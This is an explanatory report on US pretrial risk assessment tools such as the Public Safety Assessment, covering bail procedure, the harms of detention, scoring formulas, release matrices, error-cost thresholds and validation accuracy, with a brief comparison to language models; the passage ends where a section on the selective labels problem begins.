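# Pretrial risk assessment tools: accuracy, fairness audits, and whether language models can replace them

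## The pretrial release decision and the terms used to judge it

The pretrial release decision is the ruling on whether an arrested person goes free while the case is open, and on what conditions. When making this decision, judges in much of the United States see a score from a pretrial risk assessment tool, or risk tool. The tool is a fixed formula that uses a few facts about the person, such as age, current charge and past convictions, to score the chance of misconduct if the person is released before trial. Misconduct means missing a court date, called failure to appear (FTA), or being arrested or charged again, called new criminal activity (NCA).

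Critics and defenders have argued for a decade over whether pretrial risk scores are accurate enough to use and whether they treat Black defendants fairly. More recently, researchers have tried using language models instead. The disputes over accuracy and fairness both depend on how pretrial release decisions work in practice.

### From arrest to first appearance

Procedure differs by county. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) describes one version. A police officer takes the arrested person to the county jail for booking. The sheriff checks the booking information and, depending on the charge, criminal record and any past missed hearings, may release the person immediately on a signed promise to appear in court. Anyone still in jail can pay the bail amount that the county's schedule sets for the offence. The rest wait to see a judge, which state law generally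 requires within 48 hours of arrest, not counting Sundays and holidays. Meanwhile, staff of a pretrial services agency, typically the county probation department, look up the person's criminal history and write a report for the judge that includes a risk score.

In Kentucky the judge often decides on pretrial release by telephone. Darcy (2026), in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, reports that the call must come within 24 hours of booking and that the judge receives the police citation with its account of the arrest, the risk scores with a recommendation, the person's history in the state's courts, and a check of national records. Since January 2017, Kentucky's pretrial staff have had to release certain low-risk and moderate-risk people without a judge's decision if the charge is a misdemeanour with no violent or sexual element.

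The hearing, if there is one, is short. According to Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, the first appearance usually takes place one to two days after arrest and in many places lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes, often with the defendant on a video link from the jail. A prosecutor or defence lawyer may or may not be present. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, along with lawyers and pretrial officers. Interviewees described hearings of 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often five. In those courts, a pretrial officer presents the scores, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarise the evidence and recommend an outcome, and the judge talks through the factors before ruling. Scores are appealing in large part because five minutes is not long enough to read much of a file.

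The judge has four broad options. Release on recognizance lets the person go on a promise to return, without depositing money. Conditional release adds requirements such as check-ins with an officer, drug testing, an order to stay away from the alleged victim, or an electronic monitor. Cash bail requires the person to deposit money with the court to be released. The judge can also order detention outright.

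Cash bail is formally a type of release, but many defendants stay in jail because they have not paid it. Dobbie and Yang cite figures for felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties in 2009: 24 percent were released without paying, 38 percent paid and were released, 34 percent stayed in jail with unpaid bail, and 4 percent stayed in jail because a judge had refused release. Roughly nine in ten of those in jail were therefore there because of unpaid bail. A typical bail amount was $10,000, which a commercial bondsman will usually post for a non-refundable fee of 10 percent. Detained defendants in Philadelphia and Miami had average formal earnings of $4,524 a year, so the fee would be more than a fifth of their annual earnings.

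Those national figures are old, and practice varies widely. *Release Rates for Pretrial Defendants in the Superior Court, Washington, DC* (2026), from the Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia, reports that defendants were released at the outset in 78 percent of 15,064 cases filed in fiscal 2025, and at some point before trial in 89 percent. For felonies, the shares were 38 and 66 percent.

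### Flight, danger and the presumption of innocence

For most of US history, judges setting bail could lawfully consider only whether the defendant would return to court. In the 1970s, legislatures began to let them consider danger to other people as well, and the Bail Reform Act of 1984 added this to federal law. Dobbie and Yang count at least 40 states that now allow judges to consider public safety. New York is the best-known exception, where judges base the decision on flight risk alone.

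Risk tools follow this division, usually with one score for failure to appear and another for new criminal activity. Neither event quite matches the legal concern behind it. Of the released felony defendants in the 2009 data, 17 percent missed a court date, but only 3 percent were still missing a year later. Most people who fail to appear have not fled, and experiments with text-message reminders suggest that many forgot the date. An arrest is also only a rough stand-in for a crime. Within a year, 16 percent of those released had a new arrest, about half of them for a felony.

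The presumption of innocence weighs against both concerns. A defendant at a first appearance has not been convicted in the current case, so detention at that stage means jail for what the person might do. In the large counties, one in five detained felony defendants was later acquitted or had the charges dropped. Detention can also be a mistake, regardless of guilt, if the defendant would have attended every hearing and stayed out of trouble. Risk scores are relevant only to this second kind of mistake.

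### What detention does to people

The harm of detention is hard to measure because judges do not choose whom to detain at random. If detained defendants are convicted more often, that may be because judges detain the ones with stronger cases against them. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) got around this by using court scheduling in Philadelphia and Miami, where defendants are assigned to bail judges more or less by chance and some judges are much stricter than others.

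As an invented example, suppose a strict judge detains 50 percent of defendants, a lenient judge detains 40 percent, and defendants are assigned to them at random. If the strict judge's defendants are later convicted at a rate 1.4 percentage points higher, that gap must come from the extra 10 percent who were detained. Detention therefore raised their chance of conviction by 1.4 divided by 0.10, or 14 percentage points. This calculation requires that the bail judge affect the later outcome only through detention, and that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would.

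The study used the records of over 420,000 defendants and found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, about a quarter above the rate for released defendants. Most of the increase comes from guilty pleas. Release cuts the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points, according to *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper. One likely reason is that a person who has already spent weeks in jail can often plead guilty, be sentenced to time served, and go home that day. Detention also lowered the chance of formal employment three to four years after the hearing by 9.4 points, or 25 percent.

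Detention reduced failures to appear by 15.6 percentage points and new arrests before the end of the case by 18.9 points, as expected when defendants are in jail. But it increased new arrests after the case ended by 12.1 points, perhaps because the people detained had lost their jobs. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang conclude that, over both periods, detention has no net effect on future crime. They estimate its net cost to society at between $55,143 and $99,124 for a typical defendant of the kind their method can measure.

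The method covers only defendants whose fate depended on which judge they drew, so it gives no estimate for someone whom every judge would detain. These defendants made up about 13 percent of the sample and more often faced misdemeanour and non-violent charges. The cost figure also leaves out any general deterrent effect, which would favour detention, and the loss of freedom and family care, which would favour release. The finding on case outcomes has support from federal courts, which rarely use money bail. In *The Immediate Consequences of Federal Pretrial Detention* (2020), Didwania found signs across 71 federal districts that release leads to shorter sentences.

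If courts needlessly detain many people who are near the line between release and jail, a better way to identify those people would be useful, and the hope is that risk tools can provide one.

### How the tools spread

Pretrial risk assessment goes back to the Manhattan Bail Project, which the Vera Institute of Justice sponsored in New York City from 1961. Its staff interviewed arrested people who could not afford bail about their ties to the community, and recommended release on recognizance for those who seemed likely to return to court. Those released this way returned about as reliably as people who had posted a bond. Kentucky abolished commercial bail bonding in 1976 and set up a statewide pretrial service, whose officers interviewed people in jail and scored them on a point scale.

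Formulas built from large sets of court records came later. Around 2000, only twelve US jurisdictions had a pretrial risk tool. Esthappan cites a 2022 count that found such tools in use statewide in eleven states and in 228 counties elsewhere. Much of that growth came in the 2010s with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores nine factors covering age, current case and record. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. Reformers hoped that judges would see from the scores how few released people get into trouble, and that courts could then give up cash bail.

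In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, one of the most prominent of those reformers, withdrew its support for the tools. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), it argued that they are "derived from data reflecting structural racism" and deepen the inequity already in that data. The institute also conceded that some places that adopted its programme had released many more people but many had not, and that racial disparities persisted in both groups. In the same month, however, the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, the professional body for the agencies that run the tools, recommended in its revised standards that justice systems adopt such tools (NAPSA, 2020). It also called for a ban on money bail.

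All 58 of California's trial courts now use a risk tool, and 37 use the PSA or are moving to it. The state's pretrial programmes produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) traces the PSA's spread in New Mexico from one county in 2017 to 12 of 13 judicial districts by December 2025. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* describes interviews with officials at dozens of pretrial agencies, few of which were monitoring whether their tool increased release or reduced missed hearings and new arrests.

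### The statistical terms, on 1,000 invented defendants

Many quarrels about risk tools come down to which number gets divided by which. Suppose 1,000 arrested people all go free, a tool gives each of them a low, medium or high score, and the court later learns who had misconduct. (A real court learns this only about the people it released, a problem called selective labels.)

| Score | People | Misconduct | No misconduct | Share with misconduct |
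|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 80 | 420 | 16% |
| Medium | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| High | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 30 percent. If the court treats a high score as a flag, the 100 flagged people who had misconduct are *true positives* and the other 100 are *false positives*. Among the 800 people without a flag, the 200 who had misconduct are *false negatives* and the other 600 are *true negatives*.

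The *false positive rate* is the share of people without misconduct who were flagged, here 100 of 700, or 14 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with misconduct who were not flagged, here 200 of 300, or 67 percent. The *positive predictive value*, often just "predictive value", is the share of flagged people who had misconduct, here 100 of 200, or 50 percent. A defender of this tool could therefore say that it flags only 14 percent of people who had no misconduct, while a critic could say that half the people it flags had no misconduct, and both would be right.

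Accuracy alone is not very useful here, because the tool is right about 700 people in 1,000 and a rule that flagged nobody would be too. Changing the threshold for a flag reduces one type of error but increases the other. If medium scores also count as flags, the false negative rate drops to 27 percent and the false positive rate rises to 40 percent.

Predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. If the original two error rates stay the same but only 30 people in 1,000 have the outcome, as might happen with violent offences, the tool flags 10 of those 30 and about 139 of the other 970. Its predictive value then falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

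*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the outcome at the stated rate in every group. If a medium score means a 40 percent chance of misconduct, then about 40 of 100 women and 80 of 200 men with that score should commit misconduct. Even when a tool is calibrated, people with a high score may have the outcome only about half the time. In the New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues analysed, 90 percent of released people with the lowest failure-to-appear score made their court appearances, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest.

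The *AUC*, or "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs. The person with misconduct scores higher in 110,400 of them and the two tie in 65,200, so the AUC is (110,400 + 32,600) / 210,000, or about 0.68. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool can rank well and still be badly calibrated. If the makers of this tool claimed that low, medium and high meant 8, 20 and 25 percent, they would be understating every risk by half, and the AUC would still be 0.68.

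A language model is a general-purpose AI model that takes in and produces text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, not for one prediction task. A risk tool applies one written formula to the same few facts every time, so a defence lawyer with the formula can check a score by hand. A language model can take in a whole police report, but it computes its answer using billions of learned numbers that nobody set individually, and the answer may change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next.

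## How a risk score is calculated and becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the easier risk tools to examine because its whole formula is public. It gives a judge a score for failure to appear, a score for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity. The recommendation comes from a separate local table called the release matrix, so the same scores can lead to release in one county and cash bail in another.

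### Nine facts and three scores

Pretrial staff look up nine facts in court and police records, and software assigns the points. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes the rules for using the tool, lists these facts as follows.

| Fact | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
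| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction of any kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two | – | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: three or more | – | 2 | 2 |
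| Missed court dates in past two years: one | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court dates in past two years: two or more | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The formula's only demographic input is age. It does not use race, gender, employment, housing, drug use or mental health.

The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines each entry. A missed court date counts only if the court responded, for instance by issuing a warrant. A prior sentence counts only if it was for at least 14 days. Juvenile records and anything the defendant tells the staff do not count.

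The software then converts each total to a scale of 1 to 6. For violence, the judge sees only a flag, which appears if the scaled score is 4 or more. The percentages below come from a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) and show the share of released people with each outcome in the data used to build the tool.

| Scaled score | FTA points | Missed court | NCA points | New arrest | Violence points | New violent arrest |
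|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0–1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1–2 | 15% | 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 3–4 | 23% | 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 31% | 5–6 | 30% | 4 (flag) | 4.3% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 35% | 7–8 | 48% | 5 (flag) | 6.1% |
| 6 | 7 | 40% | 9–13 | 55% | 6–7 (flag) | 11.1% |

### One defendant, scored in full

Police arrest a hypothetical defendant for felony car theft a week after his 23rd birthday. He has an open shoplifting charge and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. No court has sentenced him to jail.

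For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, a total of 4 points, which converts to a scaled score of 4. For new criminal activity, he gets 3 for the open charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed date, a total of 5 points, which also converts to a scaled score of 4. For violence, the open charge and the conviction give him 2 points and no flag.

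If the police had arrested him two weeks earlier, when he was 22, he would have had 2 more NCA points. His total of 7 would have given him a score of 5, where 48 percent of people were arrested again, instead of 4, where 30 percent were. A person's risk doesn't change that much in two weeks. The difference arises because the tool changes the points for age only once, at 23, and then groups fourteen possible totals into six scores.

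A second missed court date in the past two years would instead add 2 FTA points, for a total of 6 and a score of 5. It would also add 1 NCA point, but the NCA score would stay at 4 because 5 and 6 points both convert to that score. If the current charge were violent, he would have 4 violence points and a flag, and the other two scores would not change.

### Where the points come from

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the PSA between 2011 and 2013 for the foundation that is now Arnold Ventures. According to the Stanford fact sheet, they began with 1.5 million cases from October 2001 to December 2011 and used about half. They dropped incomplete records and the cases of people who had stayed in jail, because those people had no conduct on release to observe. They tested hundreds of possible factors, including interview answers about work, family and drug use. Those answers did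 not improve the predictions, so the final tool needs no interview.

The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance of the outcome and each x is 1 if a fact applies to the person and 0 if it does not. The software picks the b values that best fit the past cases. Raising e to the power of b gives the *odds ratio*, which is the number that multiplies a person's odds when the fact applies. Suppose someone without a pending charge has a 20 percent chance of a new arrest, which is odds of 0.25. If a pending charge had an odds ratio of 3, an otherwise similar person with one would have odds of 0.75, or a chance of 43 percent.

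Lowenkamp told the Stanford team that the developers based the points on these odds ratios and rounded them, to make scoring easier and the tool more general. Adding rounded odds ratios only approximates the fitted model, because odds ratios should be multiplied or have their logarithms added. The developers defend the method as good enough because, in their data, the share of people with each outcome rises at every step of every scale.

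The weights also reflect only correlations in past cases. A pending charge adds 3 points because people with pending charges were arrested more often. That could be because they commit more crime, because police watch them more closely, or both.

### The release matrix

The PSA's points are the same everywhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids users to change them or add them up by hand, because of the risk of error. But each jurisdiction writes its own release matrix.

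In Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran a randomised trial of the PSA from 2017 to 2019, the matrix recommended a signature bond (release with no money deposited) if the FTA and NCA scores were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes this simplified version; the full matrix also divided cash bail into three price ranges. A violence flag, extradition from another state or one of several serious violent charges automatically led to a cash bail recommendation.

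Arizona Courts' *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) adds the two scores. A total of 5 or less means release on recognizance, and totals of 6, 7 and 8 mean release with increasingly strict conditions. A total of 9 or more usually means "maximum conditions" if the judge releases the person. City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* uses a grid with five levels of supervision, the highest of which calls for a detention hearing. A violence flag moves the person up one level.

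The invented defendant would fare very differently in the three places.

| Version of the defendant | FTA, NCA | Dane County | Arizona | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 4, 4 | Signature bond | Release, strictest ordinary conditions | Release, intensive supervision |
| Aged 22 | 4, 5 | Cash bail | Maximum conditions if released | Release, intensive supervision |
| Second missed court date | 5, 4 | Cash bail | Maximum conditions if released | Release, intensive supervision |
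| Violent current charge | 4, 4, flag | Cash bail | Maximum conditions if released | Detention hearing |

Any one of the three changes is enough to move the recommendation from release to cash bail in Dane County, but two of them make no difference in New Orleans.

Current PSA guidance would rule out parts of these tables. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises sites never to include detention or money conditions in a matrix and not to combine the scores into one. Dane County was replacing its matrix by 2021, according to its *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations* (2021).

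### The costs behind a cut-off

No amount of court data can settle which of the three tables is right, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means restricting someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, which means releasing someone who then has misconduct. If the chance of misconduct is p, releasing the person has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and restricting the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

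p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 percent. In the PSA's development figures, only people with the top NCA score, 55 percent of whom were arrested again, would exceed it. If a false negative is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent, and everyone with a score of 4 or more exceeds it. The 23-year-old car thief, at 30 percent, goes free under the first ratio but not the second, even though his score is the same.

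The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how much worse one error is treated than the other. In Dane County's matrix, the line fell between scores 4 and 5 on both scales. If the development figures hold there, that line is between 30 and 48 percent for new arrests and between 31 and 35 percent for missed court dates. A threshold of one third fits both ranges, and the formula gives one third when a false negative counts as twice as bad as a false positive. The matrix can therefore be read as treating a missed court date, which may be a forgotten appointment, as about as bad as a new arrest, which may be for burglary.

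The ratio is much more lopsided for the violence flag. Among released people with the lowest flagged score, 4.3 percent had a new violent arrest. Restricting all of them on that ground alone would be justified only if a violent arrest were at least 22 times as bad as restricting someone needlessly (0.957 / 0.043). Some people would accept that ratio for a serious assault, but probably fewer would for a shove.

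This calculation assumes that restriction prevents all misconduct, and that restricting someone who would otherwise have committed misconduct costs nothing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar simplification in its main analysis, and notes that some people would commit misconduct whatever the judge decides. If restriction prevents only half of the misconduct, its benefit is halved, and with a three-to-one cost ratio the threshold rises from 25 percent to 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. Counting the cost of restricting people who would have committed misconduct raises the threshold further.

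The 2021 paper examined this question using data from the Dane County trial. Its method looks for a better rule but replaces the existing one only if the new rule would do no worse in the worst case consistent with the data, here at 80 percent confidence. When the paper weighted the harm of a violent arrest at less than 11 times the harm of raising a flag, the method raised the cut-off for a flag from 4 points to 6, which would have removed 95 percent of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the existing cut-off.

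That second result is only weak support for the cut-off, since the method keeps the old rule whenever there is too little evidence to justify a change. When the researchers weighed the harm of cash bail itself instead of the harm of a flag, they found no rule reliably better than the existing one. They also could not improve on the matrix, because the data were too noisy.

### Other designs

The federal courts' Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) is also a short point scale, but it includes interview items. An officer scores the defendant's education, employment, housing and drug problems along with the criminal record and current charge. This gives a defendant credit for a steady job that a record search would miss, but being poor can also raise the score. Interviews take staff time and can be legally awkward when the person faces an open charge. The PSA's designers wanted to avoid both problems,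 according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the Dane County trial.

COMPAS is a commercial product with a long questionnaire that covers much more than criminal history. The company that sells it does not publish the full formula, so a defence lawyer who has every answer to the questionnaire still cannot recompute the score. COMPAS was built for use beyond bail, including decisions about supervision and treatment after conviction. It has several scales, and the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017) includes a separate COMPAS Pretrial Release Risk Scale. ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS is the best-known audit of any risk tool.

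A machine-learned model calculates risk without a point table. In one common design, software builds hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The weight of a missed court date can then depend on the person's age, the charge and how long ago the person missed court, whereas in the PSA one recent missed date adds 2 FTA points for everybody. This flexibility may improve prediction, but people can't find the reasons for a score by reading a single page.

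A middle course is to keep the points table but let software choose the points. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for the violence flag in their 2021 paper. When they treated a violent arrest as being as bad as raising a flag, the learned table gave no points for prior violent convictions. When they treated it as at least five times as bad, the software chose the original points. Because this judgment changed the points themselves, a learned rule may put the policy choice inside the score, where it is harder to see than in a matrix.

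### Gaps and quirks in the records

Even if anyone can check the formula, the score depends on what the records contain. In Dane County, according to Greiner and colleagues, two full-time staff members searched state, national and other databases and prepared 15 to 30 reports each court day. Lawyers for both sides usually received the report minutes before the hearing, so they had little time to spot mistakes.

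Some gaps in criminal records lower a person's score. If staff cannot tell whether an out-of-state conviction was for a violent offence, under the scoring manual they do not count it as one. If they cannot tell whether it was a felony, they usually count it as a misdemeanour. Two people with the same history can therefore get different scores if one was convicted in a state with vaguer records.

Other rules count against the defendant. A missed court date counts even if there is no record that the summons arrived, and even if the person says they were in hospital. Staff can pass the explanation on to the judge, but the points stay. Missing two cases scheduled before the same judge at the same hour counts as two failures to appear. The invented defendant's two missed dates could therefore have been on the same morning, and the second would still move him from a signature bond to cash bail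 in Dane County.

Detention can also raise a later score, because it makes people more likely to plead guilty. Under the manual, a time-served sentence of 14 days or more counts as a prior sentence to incarceration. Suppose a judge detains someone with no record on a misdemeanour charge for three weeks, and the person pleads guilty to get out. At the next arrest, that history adds 3 NCA points, 1 FTA point and 1 violence point. Someone who was released on the same charge and had it dismissed would get none of these points.

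### Charges that override the score

The PSA gives little weight to how serious the current charge is. Murder and an assault in a bar fight both add 2 violence points, and a non-violent charge adds none. Many jurisdictions have therefore added charge-based rules to the matrix. Arizona's 2015 framework moves a person up one level for charges such as stalking, arson or domestic violence, and straight to maximum conditions for murder, robbery and several others. Guidance from California Courts (2024) for a different risk tool allows a one-level increase for a similar list. In the Dane County trial, 347 of 1,891 cases (about 18 percent) bypassed the matrix because of automatic rules.

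There is a reasonable case for such rules, since a court may want to be more careful when the possible harm is greater, and a higher C_FN in the cost formula justifies a lower threshold. But the rules apply to everyone with the charge, including people whose scores suggest very little risk. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now advises against automatic "bump-ups" and would leave judges to handle unusual cases individually. This appears to be a change of position for the tool's backers, because Arizona's document, which includes bump-ups, carries a notice that it is the Arnold foundation's property. Montana Courts take the newer approach, in which a serious charge or a violence flag lets the judge depart from the matrix but does not require it.

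Charge-based rules also let whoever picks the charge influence the recommendation. In Dane County, some first appearances took place before the prosecutor had filed anything, so staff scored the charge the police had recommended. For the invented defendant, an officer's choice between a violent and a non-violent charge would decide whether he had a flag. Under the manual, staff must update the score if the charge changes, but by then he may have spent several days in jail.

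The formula is fixed nationally, but each jurisdiction also decides which offences count as violent. Jason Hanson, the court commissioner who handled most of the hearings in the trial, told the researchers that Dane County's definition covered statutes with words like "shove" and "strike" but left out firing a gun into a building. He liked the scores but doubted that the matrix was based on evidence, and suspected that it came from a debate about community standards.

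### What the labels leave out

The same score from 1 to 6 represents a different probability for each outcome. In the development data, a score of 6 meant a 40 percent chance of missing court, a 55 percent chance of a new arrest or an 11 percent chance of a new violent arrest. Verbal risk levels can be even less informative. Kentucky requires its tools to produce levels such as low, moderate and high, so Lowenkamp designed a version of the PSA that does. A judge who reads "high" cannot tell from the word alone whether it means one person in ten or one in two.

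This problem is most acute with the violence flag. The chance of a new violent arrest was 3.9 percent for people just below the cut-off and 4.3 percent for people just above it, but the first group is marked "no" and the second "yes". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research recommends that reports give the likelihood of success instead of failure. Based on the development figures, a report would then show the judge that about 96 percent of people in either group had no new violent arrest.

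## How accurately the scores predict, and what the data cannot show

A validation study compares people's risk scores with what they did after release. Studies of pretrial tools usually find an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. That is clearly better than guessing, which would give 0.5, but far from a perfect ranking, which would give 1.

### Results by outcome and by score

The PSA has been tested this way many times. Severson and colleagues checked it against 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* collects results from other places. *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, 2018) tested the federal courts' tool on the records of 85,369 released defendants. The table gives the AUC for each outcome.

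| Tool and place | Missed court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, two New Mexico districts | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| PSA, Bernalillo County, New Mexico (2021 study) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| PSA, Fulton County, Georgia | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| PSA, Thurston County, Washington | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| PTRA, federal courts | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Researchers describe similar AUCs with different adjectives. In their New Mexico study, Severson and colleagues call an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 "fair". Cohen and colleagues, who studied the federal courts, cite the same 2013 guide but describe their results as "good" to "excellent", although only two of their six AUCs are above 0.70. The two studies therefore apply different labels, "fair" and "good", to an AUC of 0.68 for new arrests.

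The AUC also doesn't show how often people with each score get into trouble. The next table compares those rates in New Mexico with the rates in the data used to build the PSA.

| Score | Missed court, development data | Missed court, New Mexico | New arrest, development data | New arrest or charge, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 27% | 23% | 20% |
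| 4 | 31% | 37% | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 35% | 50% | 48% | 34% |
| 6 | 40% | 52% | 55% | 40% |

The rates rise with every score, so the scores still rank people by risk, but the development figures predict the actual rates much less accurately. A New Mexico judge who relied on those figures would expect 35 percent of people with a failure-to-appear score of 5 to miss court, but half of them did. For new arrests, the figures instead overstate the risk at the top score. New Jersey's courts, by contrast, reported in 2019 that 53 percent of released people with the top score for new criminal activity had a new charge, close to the 55 percent in the development figures.

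The share of people who missed court differed even between the two New Mexico districts, at 35 percent in one and 21 percent in the other. Yet the AUC for missed court dates was 0.70 in both. This is possible because AUC measures only how well the scores rank people by risk. A county that wants to print percentages next to the scores needs to calculate them from its own cases and keep checking them.

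Local data can also show which parts of the formula add little to its predictions. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found, according to Severson and colleagues, that the PSA's age items had almost no relation to new arrests there. In the two districts of the later study, age in years was the strongest predictor of new arrests when machine-learning software used it directly. The two results come from different districts, and the software's measure of importance tends to favour facts that can take many values. Still, one plausible explanation is that age does matter but a single cut-off at 23 discards most of the information.

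### What "high risk" of violence means

Violent arrests before trial are rare, so even people in the highest-risk group usually have none. In New Mexico, 12.7 percent of people with a violence flag had a violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7 percent of people without the flag. In Harris County, Texas, the figures were 10.2 and 3.6 percent. In both places, flagged people were nearly three times as likely to have a new violent case.

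The flag also misses most of the violence. It marked 1,388 people in the New Mexico sample, of whom about 176 had a violent arrest or charge. Another 446 or so came from the 9,484 people without a flag. Only about 28 percent of those with the outcome had a flag, against 12 percent of those without it. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is

(1 + share flagged among people with the outcome − share flagged among people without it) / 2,

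which here is (1 + 0.28 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.58. Part of the reason this number is so low is that the flag squeezes a six-point scale into two values. The studies in Fulton and Thurston counties used the whole scale and got about 0.65.

Federal defendants have far fewer violent arrests. The PTRA sorts them into five risk categories, and the violent arrest rate rises from 0.3 percent in the lowest to 2.9 percent in the highest. A judge could accurately be told that defendants in category five are about ten times as likely to have a violent arrest as those in category one, or that 97 percent of defendants in category five have none, and might well react differently to the two statements.

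The highest category contained 2,491 released people, of whom about 72 (2.9 percent) were arrested for a violent offense. If the court had detained everyone in that category, it would have jailed roughly 34 people without a violent arrest for each person with one. Most of the violent arrests would still have happened, because category three had a rate of only 1.3 percent but contained so many more people that it produced about 270.

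Rarity is one difficulty, and the short pretrial period is another. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in their review of pretrial research, *Evidence Over Imitation*, that many defendants are free for nine months or less before their cases end. In New Mexico the average was under four months. Some people who would eventually commit a violent offence will not do so in that time, so they appear in the data as successes.

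### An arrest is not a crime, and a missed date is not flight

Validation studies test scores against arrests and missed court dates, which are only rough stand-ins for crime and flight. Some offences go unreported or unsolved, and police arrest some people for offences they did not commit. A high AUC for new arrests therefore doesn't show how much the score predicts people's behaviour and how much it predicts where police look for crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that difference affects both the criminal record used to calculate the score and the arrests researchers use to test it.

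Some arrests are also missing from the data. Researchers in Kane County, Illinois, had no statewide criminal records, so they could not count every new arrest. Cohen and colleagues searched official criminal records but had to exclude arrests by federal agents, because defendants who turn themselves in to start a sentence look the same in those records as people arrested for a new crime.

Few of the people who miss a court date have fled. Someone planning to leave the country and someone who oversleeps are recorded the same way, though a text message might be enough to get the second person to court.

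Bechtel and colleagues report that some courts calculate the failure-to-appear rate by dividing missed dates by the number of hearings, while others divide by the number of defendants. If 100 people have four hearings each and 20 of them miss one, the rate is 5 percent by the first method and 20 percent by the second. Many programmes also record outcomes only for people under supervision. In a 2009 survey that the review cites, only 37 percent of pretrial programmes could calculate a rearrest rate.

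These differences make comparisons between tools unreliable. In the federal data, 4.6 percent of people in the highest risk category missed court, compared with 10 percent of people with the lowest score in New Mexico. Federal defendants may be more likely to appear in court, but the gap could also arise because federal courts detain about half of the people they assess, and because the federal figures for missed dates come from officers' own case-management entries.

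Poor records can make testing impossible. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six districts and had to discard about 80 percent of them, largely because jail records were missing or unreliable. Some release logs were handwritten or so badly scanned that software could not read them.

### The defendants whose conduct nobody sees

Even perfect records would cover conduct on release only for the people a court released. This limitation, known as the selective labels problem, is central to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions.

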